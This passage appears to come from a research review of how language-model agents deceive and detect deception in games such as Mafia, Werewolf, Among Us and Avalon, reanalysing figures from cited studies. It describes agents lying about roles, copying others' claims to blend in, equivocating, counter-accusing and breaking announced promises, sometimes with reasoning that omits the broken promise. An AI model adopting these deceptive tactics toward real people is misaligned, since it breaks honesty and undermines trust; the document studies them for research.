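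The mafia in the silent games did at least the first of these things. Only 0.6% of its votes were for a partner, compared with 16% expected by chance. That should have given the citizens a clue, because when the town votes out a mafia member, the published record shows who voted for that player, and those voters are very likely citizens.

The mafia could remove these voters, though. Citizens who had voted for a mafia member were more likely to die that night in 30 of the 31 conditions that Huang and Xiao examined. The increase ranged from 10% to more than threefold, and in all nine combinations it was largest under silence, when the votes were the only public evidence. This is an association in the game records, and Huang and Xiao didn't run the experiments they had planned, which would have altered the published votes or the night kills. It is therefore unclear how much each contributes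 to the silent towns' losses.

A town can protect itself from coordinated votes by agreeing on a random target, because anyone who votes for someone else is immediately suspect. But Wang found an exception near the end of the game, when two werewolves and two villagers remain and the random draw picks a werewolf. The werewolves then have nothing to lose by ignoring the agreement. If they both vote for the same villager, they force a tie, which raises their chance of winning from 50% to 75%. Blind voting is therefore a useful baseline, but a mafia that plays well can win more often than that baseline predicts, even against a careful town.

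### Why speaking in turn helps so little

In the scheme of Braverman and colleagues, each player announces a number and the sum decides who leaves. If the players announced their numbers in turn, the last speaker could choose who leaves. For example, if the first 15 of 16 players announced numbers that add up to 100, dividing by 16 would leave a remainder of 4. The rule adds one to the remainder, so player 5 would leave if the last speaker said 0. A mafia member speaking last who preferred to lose player 8 could say 3 instead. When everybody announces at once, a single citizen who picks at random makes the result random.

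*Vote-Left* (Knight, 2026) considers the same problem in the television game *The Traitors*, where the players talk in turn. It proposes that each player vote for the next living player in an agreed order, so that everyone gets one vote and the random tie-break chooses who leaves. If someone votes differently, the others see it and vote that player out on a later day. Knight calculates that, with three traitors, this makes the honest players about four times as likely to win as when they vote at random and the traitors coordinate. Near the end, however, the traitors can win before anyone can punish them, so the honest players should go back to voting at random.

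Late speakers in Mafia could also adapt to what they had heard. In the first broadcast games, most citizens announced that they were citizens, while most mafia members didn't. The mafia members couldn't tell beforehand that omitting the claim would look odd, but with turn-taking they could hear others make it first. In the first turn-taking games, they made the claim 2% of the time when nobody had made it before them and 39% of the time after three other players had. The first day's vote hit a mafia member in only one of 23 of these games, compared with about four expected by chance and 13 with broadcast.

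Models other than Haiku also tend to copy. Rajasekaran and Vasileiou (2026), in *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models*, asked six current models to choose a missing word, with and without a list of invented participants who had all picked the same word. If a model sometimes chose that word on its own, listing one participant raised the chance that the model would choose it by 22 percentage points, and listing ten raised it by 49 points. Participants who picked a word with a very different meaning had almost no effect. "I am a citizen" is similarly easy to copy, since any player might plausibly say it. The comparison is limited, because a mafia member also has a motive for repeating the claim.

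Turn-taking also draws attention to whoever speaks first. Later statements named the first speaker 49% of the time, compared with 18% for the corresponding player in broadcast, where order has no meaning. The town voted out first speakers 1.66 times as often as expected by chance, and most of them were citizens. The program picks the starting seat at random each day, so this is close to an experimental result.

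But voting out first speakers can explain only a small part of the damage. With 16 players, a random vote removes the first speaker 6% of the time, and 1.66 times that is about 10%. Even if every extra vote were wasted, the town's hit rate would fall by only a few percentage points. Filling half of the later statements with remarks about a random player may do more harm, because it leaves less room for useful information.

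One-sided votes, in which at least 75% of ballots named the same player, were about equally common in the two forms, occurring on 13.8% of days with turn-taking and 13.3% with broadcast. Turn-taking therefore doesn't seem to make players follow each other into one-sided votes more often. But these votes were less accurate with turn-taking, falling on the mafia at 1.08 times the chance rate, compared with 2.53 times with broadcast. This difference accounts for about two-fifths of the overall gap in accuracy. The rest comes from the other days, when broadcast votes fell on the mafia at 1.06 times the chance rate and turn-taking votes at 0.82 times.

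Players repeated each other's accusations more often than they voted on them. When the first statement of the day was an accusation, 84% of later statements in turn-taking named the same target, but only 34% of ballots did. In broadcast, the figures were 62% and 43%. Listeners therefore seem to have given less weight to repeated accusations. This makes sense if one player's remark explains all the repetitions, whereas ten players who independently write the same name may each have noticed something.

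Huang and Xiao treat these patterns as associations. Nobody has tested whether the patterns cause turn-taking to do worse. One test would be to let the players speak in turn but remove all role claims from what they read until everyone has spoken. If the missing claim is the cause, this should restore much of the lost accuracy in the first games.

Speaking order also matters among models that have no reason to deceive each other, but it does less harm. In *When Order Matters*, Xu, Hooi and Qiao (2026) had one strong model and two weaker ones debate exam questions. When the two sides started with different answers and the group settled on one of them, it chose the strong model's answer 80% of the time if that model had spoken first and 59% if it had spoken last. Yet the group's accuracy on all questions differed by only 2.3 points between the two orders.

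Huang and Xiao also compare their result with evidence that groups make worse estimates when their members see each other's answers. But Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022), in *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, describe the findings on people as conflicting. They reanalyzed four experiments with 2,885 people and found that the effect depends partly on how the group's initial estimates are spread.

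### When players read only a few statements

Full broadcast becomes impractical in large groups. Every agent keeps the whole game in its context, the text it can take into account at once. A player who survives a long 100-player game would need a context of about 330,000 tokens (pieces of words), but the model's limit is 200,000. In the 70-player games, Huang and Xiao therefore showed each player a private random sample of eight or twelve statements a day.

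The town did worse with eight statements a day than with none. The tilt was −0.54 with eight statements and −0.07 in silence, and the interval for the difference runs from −0.71 to −0.23. The town won 10 of 40 games with eight statements and 16 of 40 in silence. With twelve statements, the tilt was −0.37, but the town won 18 games, slightly more than in silence.

The timing of the missed votes explains the apparent contradiction in the last result. Most of the shortfall came in the first ten days, and by day 21 it was no longer clear that either group was below chance. The mafia can win only in the last few days, so a town that starts badly and finishes well can win more often than its average voting accuracy suggests. Long transcripts are unlikely to have confused the agents, because the transcripts were shortest when the votes were worst.

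With 46 players, towns that read eight or twelve statements did somewhat better than silent towns, but the difference could be due to chance. The value of reading eight statements fell by 0.70 between 46 and 70 players (interval 0.24 to 1.15), perhaps partly because eight statements are 18% of what the other players write at 46 players and only 12% at 70.

A rough way to adjust for this is to compare eight statements at 46 players with twelve at 70, since the share is 17% in both. Relative to silence, the tilt was 0.23 higher at 46 players and 0.30 lower at 70. If we treat the two comparisons as independent, the interval for the 0.53 gap only just excludes zero. Group size may therefore matter even when the share is the same.

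That still doesn't explain why a few statements would be worse than none. Learning to play with limited reading may be part of the reason, since smaller societies that read four statements a day throughout also ended up no better than silent ones. Each condition with 70 players also had only one society. Families of societies that played under identical rules often differed a good deal, so another society might do better with eight statements.

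### The clue in a missing claim

In the first broadcast games, 91% of citizens and 30% of mafia members said they were citizens. The table applies these rates to a game with three mafia among 16 players, using the likelihood-ratio method from the Coup example. The second column uses the rates the societies later settled at, 13% for citizens and at most 0.6% for mafia members.

| | First games | Later games |
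|---|---|---|
| Citizens who claim | 11.8 | 1.7 |
| Mafia members who claim | 0.9 | 0.02 |
| Citizens who don't claim | 1.2 | 11.3 |
| Mafia members who don't claim | 2.1 | 3.0 |
| Chance that a player who doesn't claim is mafia | 64% | 21% |
| Chance that a player who claims is mafia | 7% | 1% |

In the first games, a missing claim raises the probability that a player is mafia from 19% to 64%. A town could therefore pick a mafia member most of the time by choosing at random among the few players who hadn't made the claim. The actual towns did nearly as well in their first-day votes, picking a mafia member in 13 of 23 games (57%). They also used other evidence. In a statistical breakdown, the missing claim accounts for only about 40% of the difference in how they treated the two sides.

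Migdał's argument that the citizens can't beat blind votes assumes that the mafia can behave exactly like citizens. Mafia members can say that they are citizens, but the clue existed because Haiku, without practice, usually didn't say so when playing the mafia. Huang and Xiao tested only this model in the main games, with its extended reasoning switched off, and they don't claim that other models would behave the same way. A model that lied about its role from the start would not give its opponents this clue.

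The clue was nearly gone by the second generation. Citizens' claims fell to 21% in the second and third generations and then settled at 13%. First-day voting accuracy fell from 3.0 times chance to 1.7 and later to 1.2. In the later games, a missing claim raised suspicion only from 19% to 21%, because most citizens didn't make the claim either.

The mafia made the claim less often than before, and most of the honest players stopped making it. Liars would be expected to do the opposite and ruin such a clue by copying the honest players, as in the Coup example. Only four of the 935 players who made the claim in the later games were mafia, so it was almost proof of innocence. If all the citizens had gone back to announcing their role, they could have identified the mafia almost by elimination, until the mafia learned to lie.

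### What the notes did

The citizens had a plausible reason to keep quiet. In broadcast games, the mafia killed citizens who had claimed their role 1.37 times as often as expected. Over the generations, the share of broadcast notes warning that players who analyze the game get killed rose from 28% to 73%.

However, the citizens had changed their behavior before they wrote much about it. Only nine of 56 societies recorded the lesson about claims early, and half of those that ever recorded it didn't do so until generation 19 or later. In the second generation, even citizens whose notes didn't mention claims made one only 19% of the time. Stopping alone would also have been risky for a citizen. About three players would not have made the claim, and the vote would probably have fallen on one of them, so that citizen would have had roughly a 30% chance of being voted out on the first day.

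To test the effect of the notes, Huang and Xiao gave different sets of fixed notes to new players with the same 40 role assignments, again with three mafia among 16. Agents without notes behaved as in the first games. Ninety-five percent of the citizens announced their role, and the town won 31 of 40 games, with a tilt of 1.36.

With any of six sets of notes from generation 60, only 2% to 24% of citizens announced their role. The average tilt fell by 1.37 with notes from broadcast societies and by 1.25 with notes from silent ones, returning the towns to about the level of blind votes. The drop was clear for five of the six sets. The notes caused it, since the experiment changed nothing else.

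The players who wrote notes in silent societies had never made or heard a role claim, so they can't have learned from experience that claims were dangerous. Yet their notes suppressed claims almost as well as the other notes did. This suggests that just having a page of strategy in the prompt changes how the model opens the game, perhaps because it starts to write like an analyst. Huang and Xiao say they can't rule out such an effect. A test with equally long notes about something irrelevant would help check this.

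The content of the notes also mattered. When they included advice to announce one's role, 79% of citizens did so. With one set from a broadcast society, citizens rarely announced their role, yet first-day votes hit the mafia at 3.7 times the chance rate, so these notes seem to have replaced the old clue with another. That set also had the smallest loss compared with no notes, and the loss could be due to chance.

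The lost clue only partly explains why agents without notes did better. Their advantage was about as large from the second day onward, when players also had votes and deaths to discuss. The notes may have made citizens more guarded in general, which would fit the growing number of warnings about being killed for good analysis.

The way the agents passed on their notes may have made this worse. *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (2025) describes agents that closely follow stored experience, including its mistakes. Choosing more carefully which memories to add and delete improved performance there by 10 percentage points on average. In the Mafia societies, winners and losers all passed on their notes, and nothing favored the notes of successful players.

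After the first few generations, most societies showed no clear trend, although their agents kept rewriting nearly all of their notes. The broadcast towns with five mafia among 16 players did get worse. They won 9 of their first 15 games (60%) but only 26% overall. Agents in these games played mafia five times as often as in games with one mafia member, so the mafia may have learned faster, but the experiment can't separate this from the effect of having more mafia in each game.

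Broadcast kept its lead over silence long after most role claims had disappeared, so the missing claim can't be the main source of that lead. Mafia members also accused others only 0.3 times as often as citizens did, which may have given the towns another clue. Writing alone doesn't seem to explain the lead. As in Werewolves, Huang and Xiao replaced the public statement with private planning, and this didn't improve the votes in either of the two families they tested, though they didn't match the amount of computation.

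### Few lies and a detective who helped little

Mafia members rarely lied outright about their roles, claiming to be citizens in 60 of 27,972 statements (0.2%) over all the broadcast games. Those who did were voted out that day about 1.8 times as often as expected, although the interval extends almost to no difference. The count covers only explicit claims about a player's own role, so it leaves out other deception, such as accusing an innocent player or pretending to be puzzled.

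False claims were more common when players spoke in turn, but the liars were seldom the first to make them. Of 221 first-day lies told by mafia members in later speaking positions, 220 came after another player had made the same claim.

Huang and Xiao also added a detective to games with 26 players and four mafia. The town won 65% of 120 games, compared with 61% in matched games without a detective, a difference that could easily be due to chance. With a detective whom everyone trusted, the town should have won about 77%.

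The detective had less to report at first than the Seer in Werewolves, because its first inspection had a 16% chance of finding a mafia member, compared with 40% for a Seer among six players. In 40 of the 46 recorded cases in which a detective announced its role, the mafia killed it the next night. No mafia member pretended to be the detective in these games, so the other citizens could have safely believed every announcement.

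## What deceivers say in discussion and how well listeners detect it

The mafia members in Huang and Xiao's games almost never claimed to be citizens, but players can mislead others without lying about their role. Several groups of researchers have studied such conversations statement by statement to see how deceivers talk and whether listeners can detect them by what they say. Deceivers sound slightly different from honest players, but the difference is a weak clue. Listeners can do much better when an honest player knows who the deceiver is and says so clearly, though even then some models vote no better than chance.

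### Vague statements and outright lies

In the video game Among Us, crewmates do small jobs around a map while impostors try to kill them unseen. In *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems*, Milkowski and Weninger (2026) had Llama 3.2 agents play 1,100 games of a text version with four to eight players. When a player reports a body or calls an emergency meeting, the players make three rounds of statements, then vote on whom to eject. The crewmates win by finishing their jobs or ejecting every impostor, and the impostors win once they match the crewmates in number.

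Google's Gemini labeled every statement by its function, or "speech act", and by its form of deception. Speech acts include directives, which try to get others to do something ("Let's all check Electrical next"), and representatives, which assert a fact, as an alibi does. The forms of deception were falsification (stating something false), concealment (leaving out something relevant) and equivocation (misleading by being vague, without saying anything false). Gemini labeled 91.2% of the deceptive statements as equivocations, 2.2% as falsifications and 0.7% as concealments, and couldn't classify the other 6%.

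To check the deception labels, two people, Gemini and ChatGPT labeled the same 50 statements. The two people agreed on 73% of them, Gemini and the people on 86%, and Gemini and ChatGPT on 64%. This is less reassuring than it looks. Two coders who handed out the four labels at random, in the proportions Gemini found, would agree about

0.912² + 0.060² + 0.022² + 0.007² ≈ 84%

of the time. The people agreed less often than that, so they may have seen less equivocation than Gemini did, although 50 statements are too few to be sure. The published list also has no label for an honest statement. Its example of equivocation is "I was near Storage earlier, but I didn't really see what happened", which a crewmate could say in all honesty. The labels are therefore better evidence that impostors seldom invented facts than that their vagueness was deceptive.

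The speech-act labels are even less reliable. Gemini labeled 98% of statements as directives. If two human coders had each done the same, they would have agreed on at least 96% of statements, but the human coders agreed on only 72%. When Gemini labeled the full set three times, only 41% of statements got the same label every time.

Equivocation was more frequent in games with more ejections (a correlation of 0.57), and Milkowski and Weninger conclude from this that impostors equivocate more under suspicion. But every ejection requires a meeting with three rounds of talk, so these games probably had more statements of every kind. The share of statements that equivocate would be a better measure. Milkowski and Weninger also say impostors became more assertive before an ejection. At that point, impostors asserted facts in 1.2% of their statements, which was more often than crewmates did but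 less often than impostors did overall (1.7%).

No form of deception predicted who won, and neither did the amount of discussion. Crews that ejected more players won more often. Every game included discussion, so these associations can't show whether talking helped either side.

In *WOLF*, Agarwal, Rana and colleagues (2025) had agents in eight-player games of Werewolf privately record whether each of their own statements was deceptive and in what way, because a speaker should know better than an outside coder whether it meant to deceive. The other players judged the same statements. Fabrication was rare here too, making up only 10% of the statements that speakers called deceptive, while 45% left something out.

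Agarwal and colleagues say that werewolves deceived in 31% of their turns, but their breakdown by role gives 76%, so the actual rate is unclear.

| Role | Own statements the speaker called deceptive | Average share of observers who thought so |
|---|---|---|
| Villager | 107 of 150 (71%) | 50% |
| Werewolf | 56 of 74 (76%) | 60% |
| Seer | 45 of 61 (74%) | 62% |
| Doctor | 27 of 39 (69%) | 61% |

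Agarwal and colleagues say the breakdown covers all 100 games, but it includes only 324 statements, which is about the total for ten games at the reported average of 32 per game. Elsewhere, they count 7,320 statements across the 100 games.

In these Werewolf games, villagers called their own statements deceptive nearly as often as werewolves did, and chance could easily explain the difference. Agarwal and colleagues say that the villagers were reporting hedging and cautious omissions. These self-labels don't distinguish a werewolf's false alibi from a villager withholding a suspicion.

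### What a single statement gives away

The observers in WOLF could hardly tell deceptive statements from honest ones. By the published counts, they flagged 57% of the statements that speakers had called deceptive and 44% of those that speakers had called honest. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1.3, so a flag should raise a 50% chance of deception only to about 56%.

Agarwal and colleagues report a precision of 71–73%, which is the share of flags that fell on deceptive statements. Like challenge accuracy in a bluffing game, precision depends on how often speakers deceive. Speakers had called 72% of the judged statements deceptive, so observers who flagged statements at random would have reached the same precision. Precision calculated from the counts is 77%, slightly better than chance. The reported accuracy of 52% is also lower than the 57% calculated from the counts, and an observer who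 called every statement deceptive would have scored 72%.

Agarwal and colleagues found that, on average, 40% of observers flagged a fabrication, 58% flagged an omission and 51% flagged an honest statement. This suggests that observers catch omissions more reliably than fabrications, the opposite of what the paper concludes, though there were only 28 fabrications.

The observers' suspicion of werewolves rose from about 52% to 62% over the rounds, while their suspicion of villagers stayed around 45%. The rise may come from the votes and deaths that accumulate over a game rather than from better reading of the statements. On average, the observers were at least as suspicious of the Seer as of the werewolves, apparently because a Seer hiding what it knows sounds much like a liar. Their suspicion of the Seer fell from 57% to 49% once it had revealed its results.

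Roles affect how players talk, so comparing everyone on the werewolves' side with everyone else can make a Seer's reports look like a mark of honesty. Cui, Yang and colleagues (2026) tried to reduce this problem in *Tells of a Lying Machine*. They collected 5,404 public statements from 150 Chinese-language games of Werewolf played by 12 models. For the main comparison, they kept only statements by ordinary werewolves (1,394) and by ordinary villagers (1,791), who have no special powers to report on. They counted words from several lists, such as words of certainty, and adjusted for the model and the length of the statement.

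Werewolves used slightly more words of certainty than villagers did (0.074 more per 100 words) and slightly more words of uncertainty (0.072 more). The certainty difference is one extra word in about 1,350. Because the platform cut every speech off at 240 characters, a werewolf would need at least six full-length speeches to say that many words. If one picks a werewolf's statement and a villager's at random, the werewolf's scores higher on certainty about 52% of the time, counting ties as half.

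The clearest difference was in words of emotional emphasis, where the corresponding figure is 57%. Nearly all of this difference came from one word, *tai* ("too"), and it disappeared when Cui and colleagues removed that word from the list. One werewolf used it to call two matching inspection reports "too much of a coincidence", which is an argument about evidence and doesn't show any particular emotion.

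Three people rated 392 statements without knowing who had made them, and they found somewhat more signs of deception. They rated werewolves higher than villagers for over-explaining themselves (by 0.42 points on a scale from 0 to 3) and for trying to seem reliable or fair (by 0.32 points). They didn't rate werewolves as more overconfident, even though werewolves used more words of certainty, probably because the annotators also considered whether a player had grounds for being certain.

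Five language models then tried to guess a speaker's side from one statement, given two labeled examples from each side. They were right 60.8% to 70.2% of the time. Half the statements came from werewolves, so random guessing would have scored 50%. In a six-player game with two mafia members, each other player has a 40% chance of being mafia from a villager's point of view. If a model with this accuracy misjudges mafia members and villagers at the same rate, its verdict of "mafia" would raise that chance to between 51% and 61%. A villager relying only on that verdict would still be wrong in about four or five out of ten accusations.

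Cui and colleagues warn that they measured how werewolves talk, which is not the same as how liars talk. They didn't check whether any statement was true, and a werewolf may state facts while a villager makes an honest mistake. High classifier accuracy can also be misleading. A simple classifier based on short strings of characters distinguished the werewolves' side from ordinary villagers with 88% accuracy, but it distinguished those villagers from honest players with special powers, such as the Seer and the Witch, with 90% accuracy. Neither of those last two groups is on the werewolves' side, so the classifier must have picked up something other than deception.

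Part of the difference seems to come from the role. Cui and colleagues took 200 points in real games where a villager had spoken, and asked six models to write a new speech for each. The models saw the same public conversation under both prompts, which made them either villagers speaking normally or werewolves told to speak as villagers. The werewolf prompt raised words of certainty by 0.164 per 100 words, more than twice the difference in the real games. But that prompt changed the instructions as well as the role, so a model may have overdone its certainty because it was told to imitate a villager.

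### Reading the rest of the conversation

A listener in a real game hears many statements and can compare them. In *Hidden in Plain Text*, Kao, Vats and Davis (2026) had a detector built on GPT-4-Turbo read whole transcripts of Mafia games and name the two mafia members. It named at least one correctly 52% of the time in 35 games between GPT-4o agents and 59% of the time in 28 games between people. Kao and colleagues conclude that language models deceive better than people do.

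The comparison doesn't support that. The percentages come from 111 transcripts of the model games and 87 of the human ones, and the same game appears several times because the detector read it up to the end of day 1, then up to the end of day 2, and so on. Even if every transcript were independent, the 95% interval for the 6-point difference would run from about −8 to 20 points, and the repetition makes the true interval wider. Guessing was also easier in the human games, which were slightly smaller on average. Two random guesses would include a mafia member 40% of the time in the human games and 38% of the time in the model games, so the detector's advantage over guessing differed by only about 4 points.

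The daily results are less consistent than the averages suggest. The last column shows how often two guesses would include at least one mafia member in a ten-player game if the guesser ruled out everyone who had died at night, because the mafia kills only bystanders.

| Transcript up to | Model games | Human games | Guessing among players not killed at night |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | 31% of 35 | 46% of 28 | 38% |
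| Day 2 | 51% of 35 | 57% of 28 | 42% |
| Day 3 | 69% of 32 | 74% of 23 | 46% |
| Day 4 | 78% of 9 | 63% of 8 | 52% |

The detector did better on the model games by day 4, but there were too few games to conclude much from this. It did worst on the first day of the model games, when it had the least evidence other than talk, and its results were slightly worse than guessing.

The two sets of transcripts also differ greatly in length. A model game had about 269 messages of 110 words, or some 29,500 words in total, while a human game had about 73 messages of six words, or 430 in total. Kao and colleagues reject the possibility that the longer transcripts overwhelmed the detector, because accuracy rose with each additional day. But each day also adds votes and deaths, which could improve the detector's guesses even if most of the talk made them worse.

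Even with messages of equal length, a lower detection rate would not necessarily mean better lying. The detector flags players who stand out, and it flagged one innocent GPT-4o agent partly for being defensive and suggesting that others were steering the conversation. If bystanders played by a model behave suspiciously, the mafia becomes harder to find even if it lies no better. A fairer test would put people and models in the same games, with the same message length for everyone.

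Earlier dialogue might also help a listener judge a particular statement, for example by exposing a contradiction. Clay, Jimenez-Ruiz and Madhyastha (2026) tested this in *Looking Into The Past*, using 2,384 messages from 20 games of Avalon between people. Good players also have reason to lie in this game, because one of them, Merlin, must keep that role secret from the evil side. Gemini 2.0 Flash labeled each message as true or deceptive, once given only that message and once given all the earlier messages in the game as well.

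The earlier messages raised balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates on true and on deceptive messages, only from 52.0% to 52.5%, where guessing gives 50%. Clay and colleagues present the rise in overall accuracy, from 37.8% to 69.5%, as a large improvement, but 82% of the messages were true, so calling every message true would have scored 82%.

These two measures are enough to work out how Gemini's labeling of true and deceptive messages changed. If a is the share of true messages it labeled correctly and b is the share of deceptive messages it labeled correctly, then accuracy is 0.82a + 0.18b and balanced accuracy is (a + b)/2. Solving for a and b gives the last two rows.

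| | Message alone | With earlier messages |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 37.8% | 69.5% |
| Balanced accuracy | 52.0% | 52.5% |
| Deceptive messages caught | 74% | 26% |
| True messages wrongly called deceptive | 70% | 21% |

Gemini became much less suspicious. It stopped flagging most of the honest messages as deceptive, but it also stopped flagging most of the deceptive ones. A Coup player who did the same would challenge fewer claims without getting better at choosing which to challenge. Clay and colleagues say they found it hard to label the messages correctly, so labeling errors may hide some real skill.

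### Taking the persuasion out of a speech

How forcefully someone speaks may also mislead listeners. Song, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Survival*, tested this on Werewolf games played by people on the television show *Panda Kill*. At chosen moments, a model received the public record of the game so far, from the viewpoint of the best player on the side that went on to win, and had to vote and name the players on the other side. Its decision score averages how often its vote matched that player's and how well it identified the opponents.

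In one version of the test, Song and colleagues replaced all the speeches with neutral summaries. These kept every claim, vote and known event, and who had said what, but dropped commands and other forceful language. For example, "I'm the real Guard, vote out Player 10" would become something like "Player 7 claims to be the Guard and supports voting out Player 10." This removes the pressure in a speech but keeps any lies, such as a false claim to be the Guard.

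| Model | Original speeches | Neutral summaries | Relative change | Change as published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 43.0% | 43.2% | +0.5% | −4.1% |
| GPT-5-mini | 56.4% | 57.3% | +1.7% | +1.6% |
| GPT-5 | 61.7% | 62.5% | +1.3% | +1.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 68.1% | 68.8% | +1.0% | +1.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 53.8% | 56.7% | +5.4% | +6.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 49.6% | 52.9% | +6.7% | +6.7% |

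The published changes for GPT-5-nano and DeepSeek-R1 don't match the scores that Song and colleagues report elsewhere. By those scores, all six models did at least slightly better with neutral summaries, but only DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash gained at least 3 percentage points. Their scores on the voting task alone varied by 4 or 5 points between identical runs. Each model also saw only one version of each question, so differences between the questions add more noise.

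Song and colleagues think that models sometimes take a persuasive statement as an instruction to them, which would fit the way agents in Survivor and Dead Last followed calls to vote. But the effect on decisions looks small. The wording also carried useful information, since the neutral summaries lowered the scores of DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash by about 5% on a separate set of multiple-choice questions about tactics and other players' intentions. Higher decision scores don't always mean better detection, because when the player whose vote serves as the standard was a werewolf, the "right" vote may have been against an innocent villager.

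### An honest witness against a deceiver

It is hard to tell which players were responsible for a win in a full game of Werewolf. In *Game Arena*, Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues (2026) had newer models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, play about 31,000 eight-player games and used the results to estimate each model's skill separately as Werewolf, Seer, Doctor and Villager. But the Werewolf estimate still combines how well a model lies during the day with how well it picks victims at night.

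*Deceive, Detect, and Disclose* (Costa and Vicente, 2025) uses a four-player game called Mini-Mafia, in which the night always goes the same way. The single mafia member kills a random villager, and the detective investigates the mafia member. The detective then knows who the mafia member is, but the remaining villager doesn't know either player's role. These three players talk for two rounds and then vote, and the town wins if the mafia member gets the most votes. The mafia member and the detective can be expected to vote against each other, so the villager normally decides the game.

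Costa and Vicente give each model one number for each role, m for deceiving as the mafia member, d for disclosing as the detective and v for detecting as the villager. The probability p that the mafia wins is then

logit(p) = v × (m − d).

The formula is the simplest one that meets three conditions. The outcome must depend on the difference between the deceiver's skill and the detective's, and it must be 50/50 both when they are equally skilled and when the villager doesn't respond to what they say.

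The formula was fitted to 14,000 games between ten models, 100 for each of 140 combinations. For combinations left out of the fitting, its predictions of the mafia's win rate were typically off by about 8.5 percentage points. With 100 games per combination, chance alone would produce an error of around 5 points, and predicting 50% every time would be off by about 18. At least two of the three players in every combination were the same model, so it is less certain that the formula would work for three different models.

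In Mini-Mafia, a villager who ignored the conversation would be right half the time, so the game can show how much discussion helps a listener without needing a silent version. As the villager, Grok 3 Mini was right 85.7% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4 only 50.6%. In one game, a detective played by GPT-5 Mini immediately said that she had investigated Bob and that he was the mafia member. Bob answered that this was "suspiciously convenient". The villager, Claude Sonnet 4, called Bob's reply defensive and said it was leaning toward believing the detective, then voted against her. It seems to have spotted the liar but failed to act on its own conclusion, though one game can't show how common this was.

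The detectives differed just as much. GPT-5 Mini, the best of them, revealed what it knew in the first round of talk in 99.8% of games. In 70% of games, Llama 3.1 8B never revealed that it was the detective. Detectives did about 7 points better when they spoke last. Almost every mafia member responded to an accusation by accusing the detective in return, so skill at deceiving depended on how well they made that counter-accusation.

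Costa and Vicente call v detection, but in their formula it measures how strongly the villager responds to the other two. Some invented values show the difference. Each cell gives the mafia's chance of winning.

| | v = 0 | v = 1 | v = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detective more skilled (m − d = −1) | 50% | 27% | 12% |
| Equally skilled | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Mafia member more skilled (m − d = 1) | 50% | 73% | 88% |

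A villager that responds more to the discussion helps the town if the detective is more convincing than the mafia member, but hurts it if the mafia member is more convincing. If the detective keeps quiet, as Llama 3.1 8B usually did, a villager that pays close attention to the discussion could do worse than one that votes at random.

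## Promises made before acting, where nobody can challenge

In the games covered so far, a liar risked a challenge or a vote. In several experiments from 2026, agents announce what they will do and then act, and nobody can challenge the announcement. No rule punishes a false one. Without talk, these games would contain no false claims, unlike silent Coup, where a move can itself be a false claim. In three of the experiments, models broke roughly half of their announcements, but the rates depend heavily on the game and on what the researchers count. Many broken announcements did the listeners no harm, and in one experiment the models hadn't chosen the announcements they broke.

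### Threats that agents didn't carry out

In *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?*, Bhandary, Carucci and colleagues (2026) had 20 GPT-5-mini agents build industry and armies for up to 40 turns. Each agent had about five neighbors and could attack one with a smaller army to take some of its industry. Industry and armies used up a shared biosphere, and everybody lost if it ran out. In games where agents could talk, each agent told its neighbors whom it would attack next turn, if anyone.

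Of these declarations, 44% turned out false when the prompt didn't permit lying and 65% when it did. A false declaration could be a bluff (threatening an attack and not making it), a diversion (naming one target and attacking another) or a backstab (promising peace and attacking). Permission to lie doubled diversions from 17% to 34% of declarations. Backstabs stayed between 0.4% and 2%, so bluffs made up about 26% without permission and 30% with it.

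The 44% probably includes many changes of plan. By the next turn, the named target might have built a larger army or lost its industry to someone else, and a sensible agent would then leave it alone. The 21-point rise is better evidence of deliberate lying, because only the permission to lie changed. But that permission might also make agents change their plans more often.

Backstabs may have been rare because the agents seldom promised peace, which an agent must do before it can backstab. Bhandary and colleagues conclude instead that the agents avoided breaking such promises. The agents made about 334 attacks per run. The 20 agents could take at most 800 turns between them, and they took fewer because nearly two-thirds of them died before the end. If only 5% of declarations promised peace and 1% of all declarations were backstabs, agents would have broken one promise of peace in five.

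In some runs, each agent saw a record of how truthful its neighbors had been. This was the closest thing in the game to a penalty for lying, but the overall rate of false declarations stayed about the same.

Declarations didn't make the agents more peaceful either. Attacks rose from 303 per run without declarations to 334 with them, and the share of agents that survived fell from 65% to 35%. But the biosphere ran out in 7% of runs, down from 40%. Among runs with declarations but no truthfulness records, 40% of agents survived when the prompt permitted lying and 26% when it didn't, so more false declarations didn't mean a worse outcome for the group.

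*Evolving Deception* (2026) describes a similar effect of permission on agents that bid against each other. The agents already deceived by default, and telling GPT-5 that it could deceive raised its deception density from 0.64 to 0.78 without improving win rates.

### Promises that the models didn't choose

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, tested nine models on six textbook games with three to five players. They assigned the announcements so that every model faced the same temptations. They then told each model what it and the other players had announced, and asked for its actual move.

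In one of the games, three people fish in a lake, and each can catch up to five fish. If the total exceeds nine, the lake collapses and nobody gets anything. Only the total of the other two catches matters to a player, and it can be anything from 0 to 10. With the six announcements the model itself might have made, this gives 66 cases, and the researchers ran all of them.

Suppose the model has announced two fish and the others four each. If everyone keeps their word, the total is ten and the lake collapses. If the model catches one fish instead, the lake survives and the model earns 1, so both it and the group gain. If it catches none, the lake also survives, but the model gains nothing. Catching more than two changes nothing, because the lake collapses anyway.

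Shi and colleagues sort broken promises into four types by comparing the result with what would have happened if everybody had kept their word. When a case allowed a "win-win" deviation, which benefits the player without hurting the group, the models made one 72.9% of the time. They made "selfish" deviations, which benefit the player at the group's expense, in 38.4% of the cases that allowed them. The rates were 27.7% for "altruistic" deviations, which help the group without benefiting the player, and 19.3% for "sabotaging" ones, which help neither.

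The models seem about half as willing to break a promise when breaking it hurts the group. But part of that difference may come from the games, since some contain only selfish opportunities and others only win-win and sabotaging ones.

The table shows how often each model broke its announcement, averaged over the games and group sizes. The last column, calculated from the published counts, shows how often in those cases GPT-5.1 judged that the model's stated reasoning did not mention the announcement.

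| Model | Announcements broken | Of these, reasoning doesn't mention the announcement |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 68.2% | 39% |
| GPT-5-mini | 66.7% | 83% |
| GPT-5 | 63.9% | 45% |
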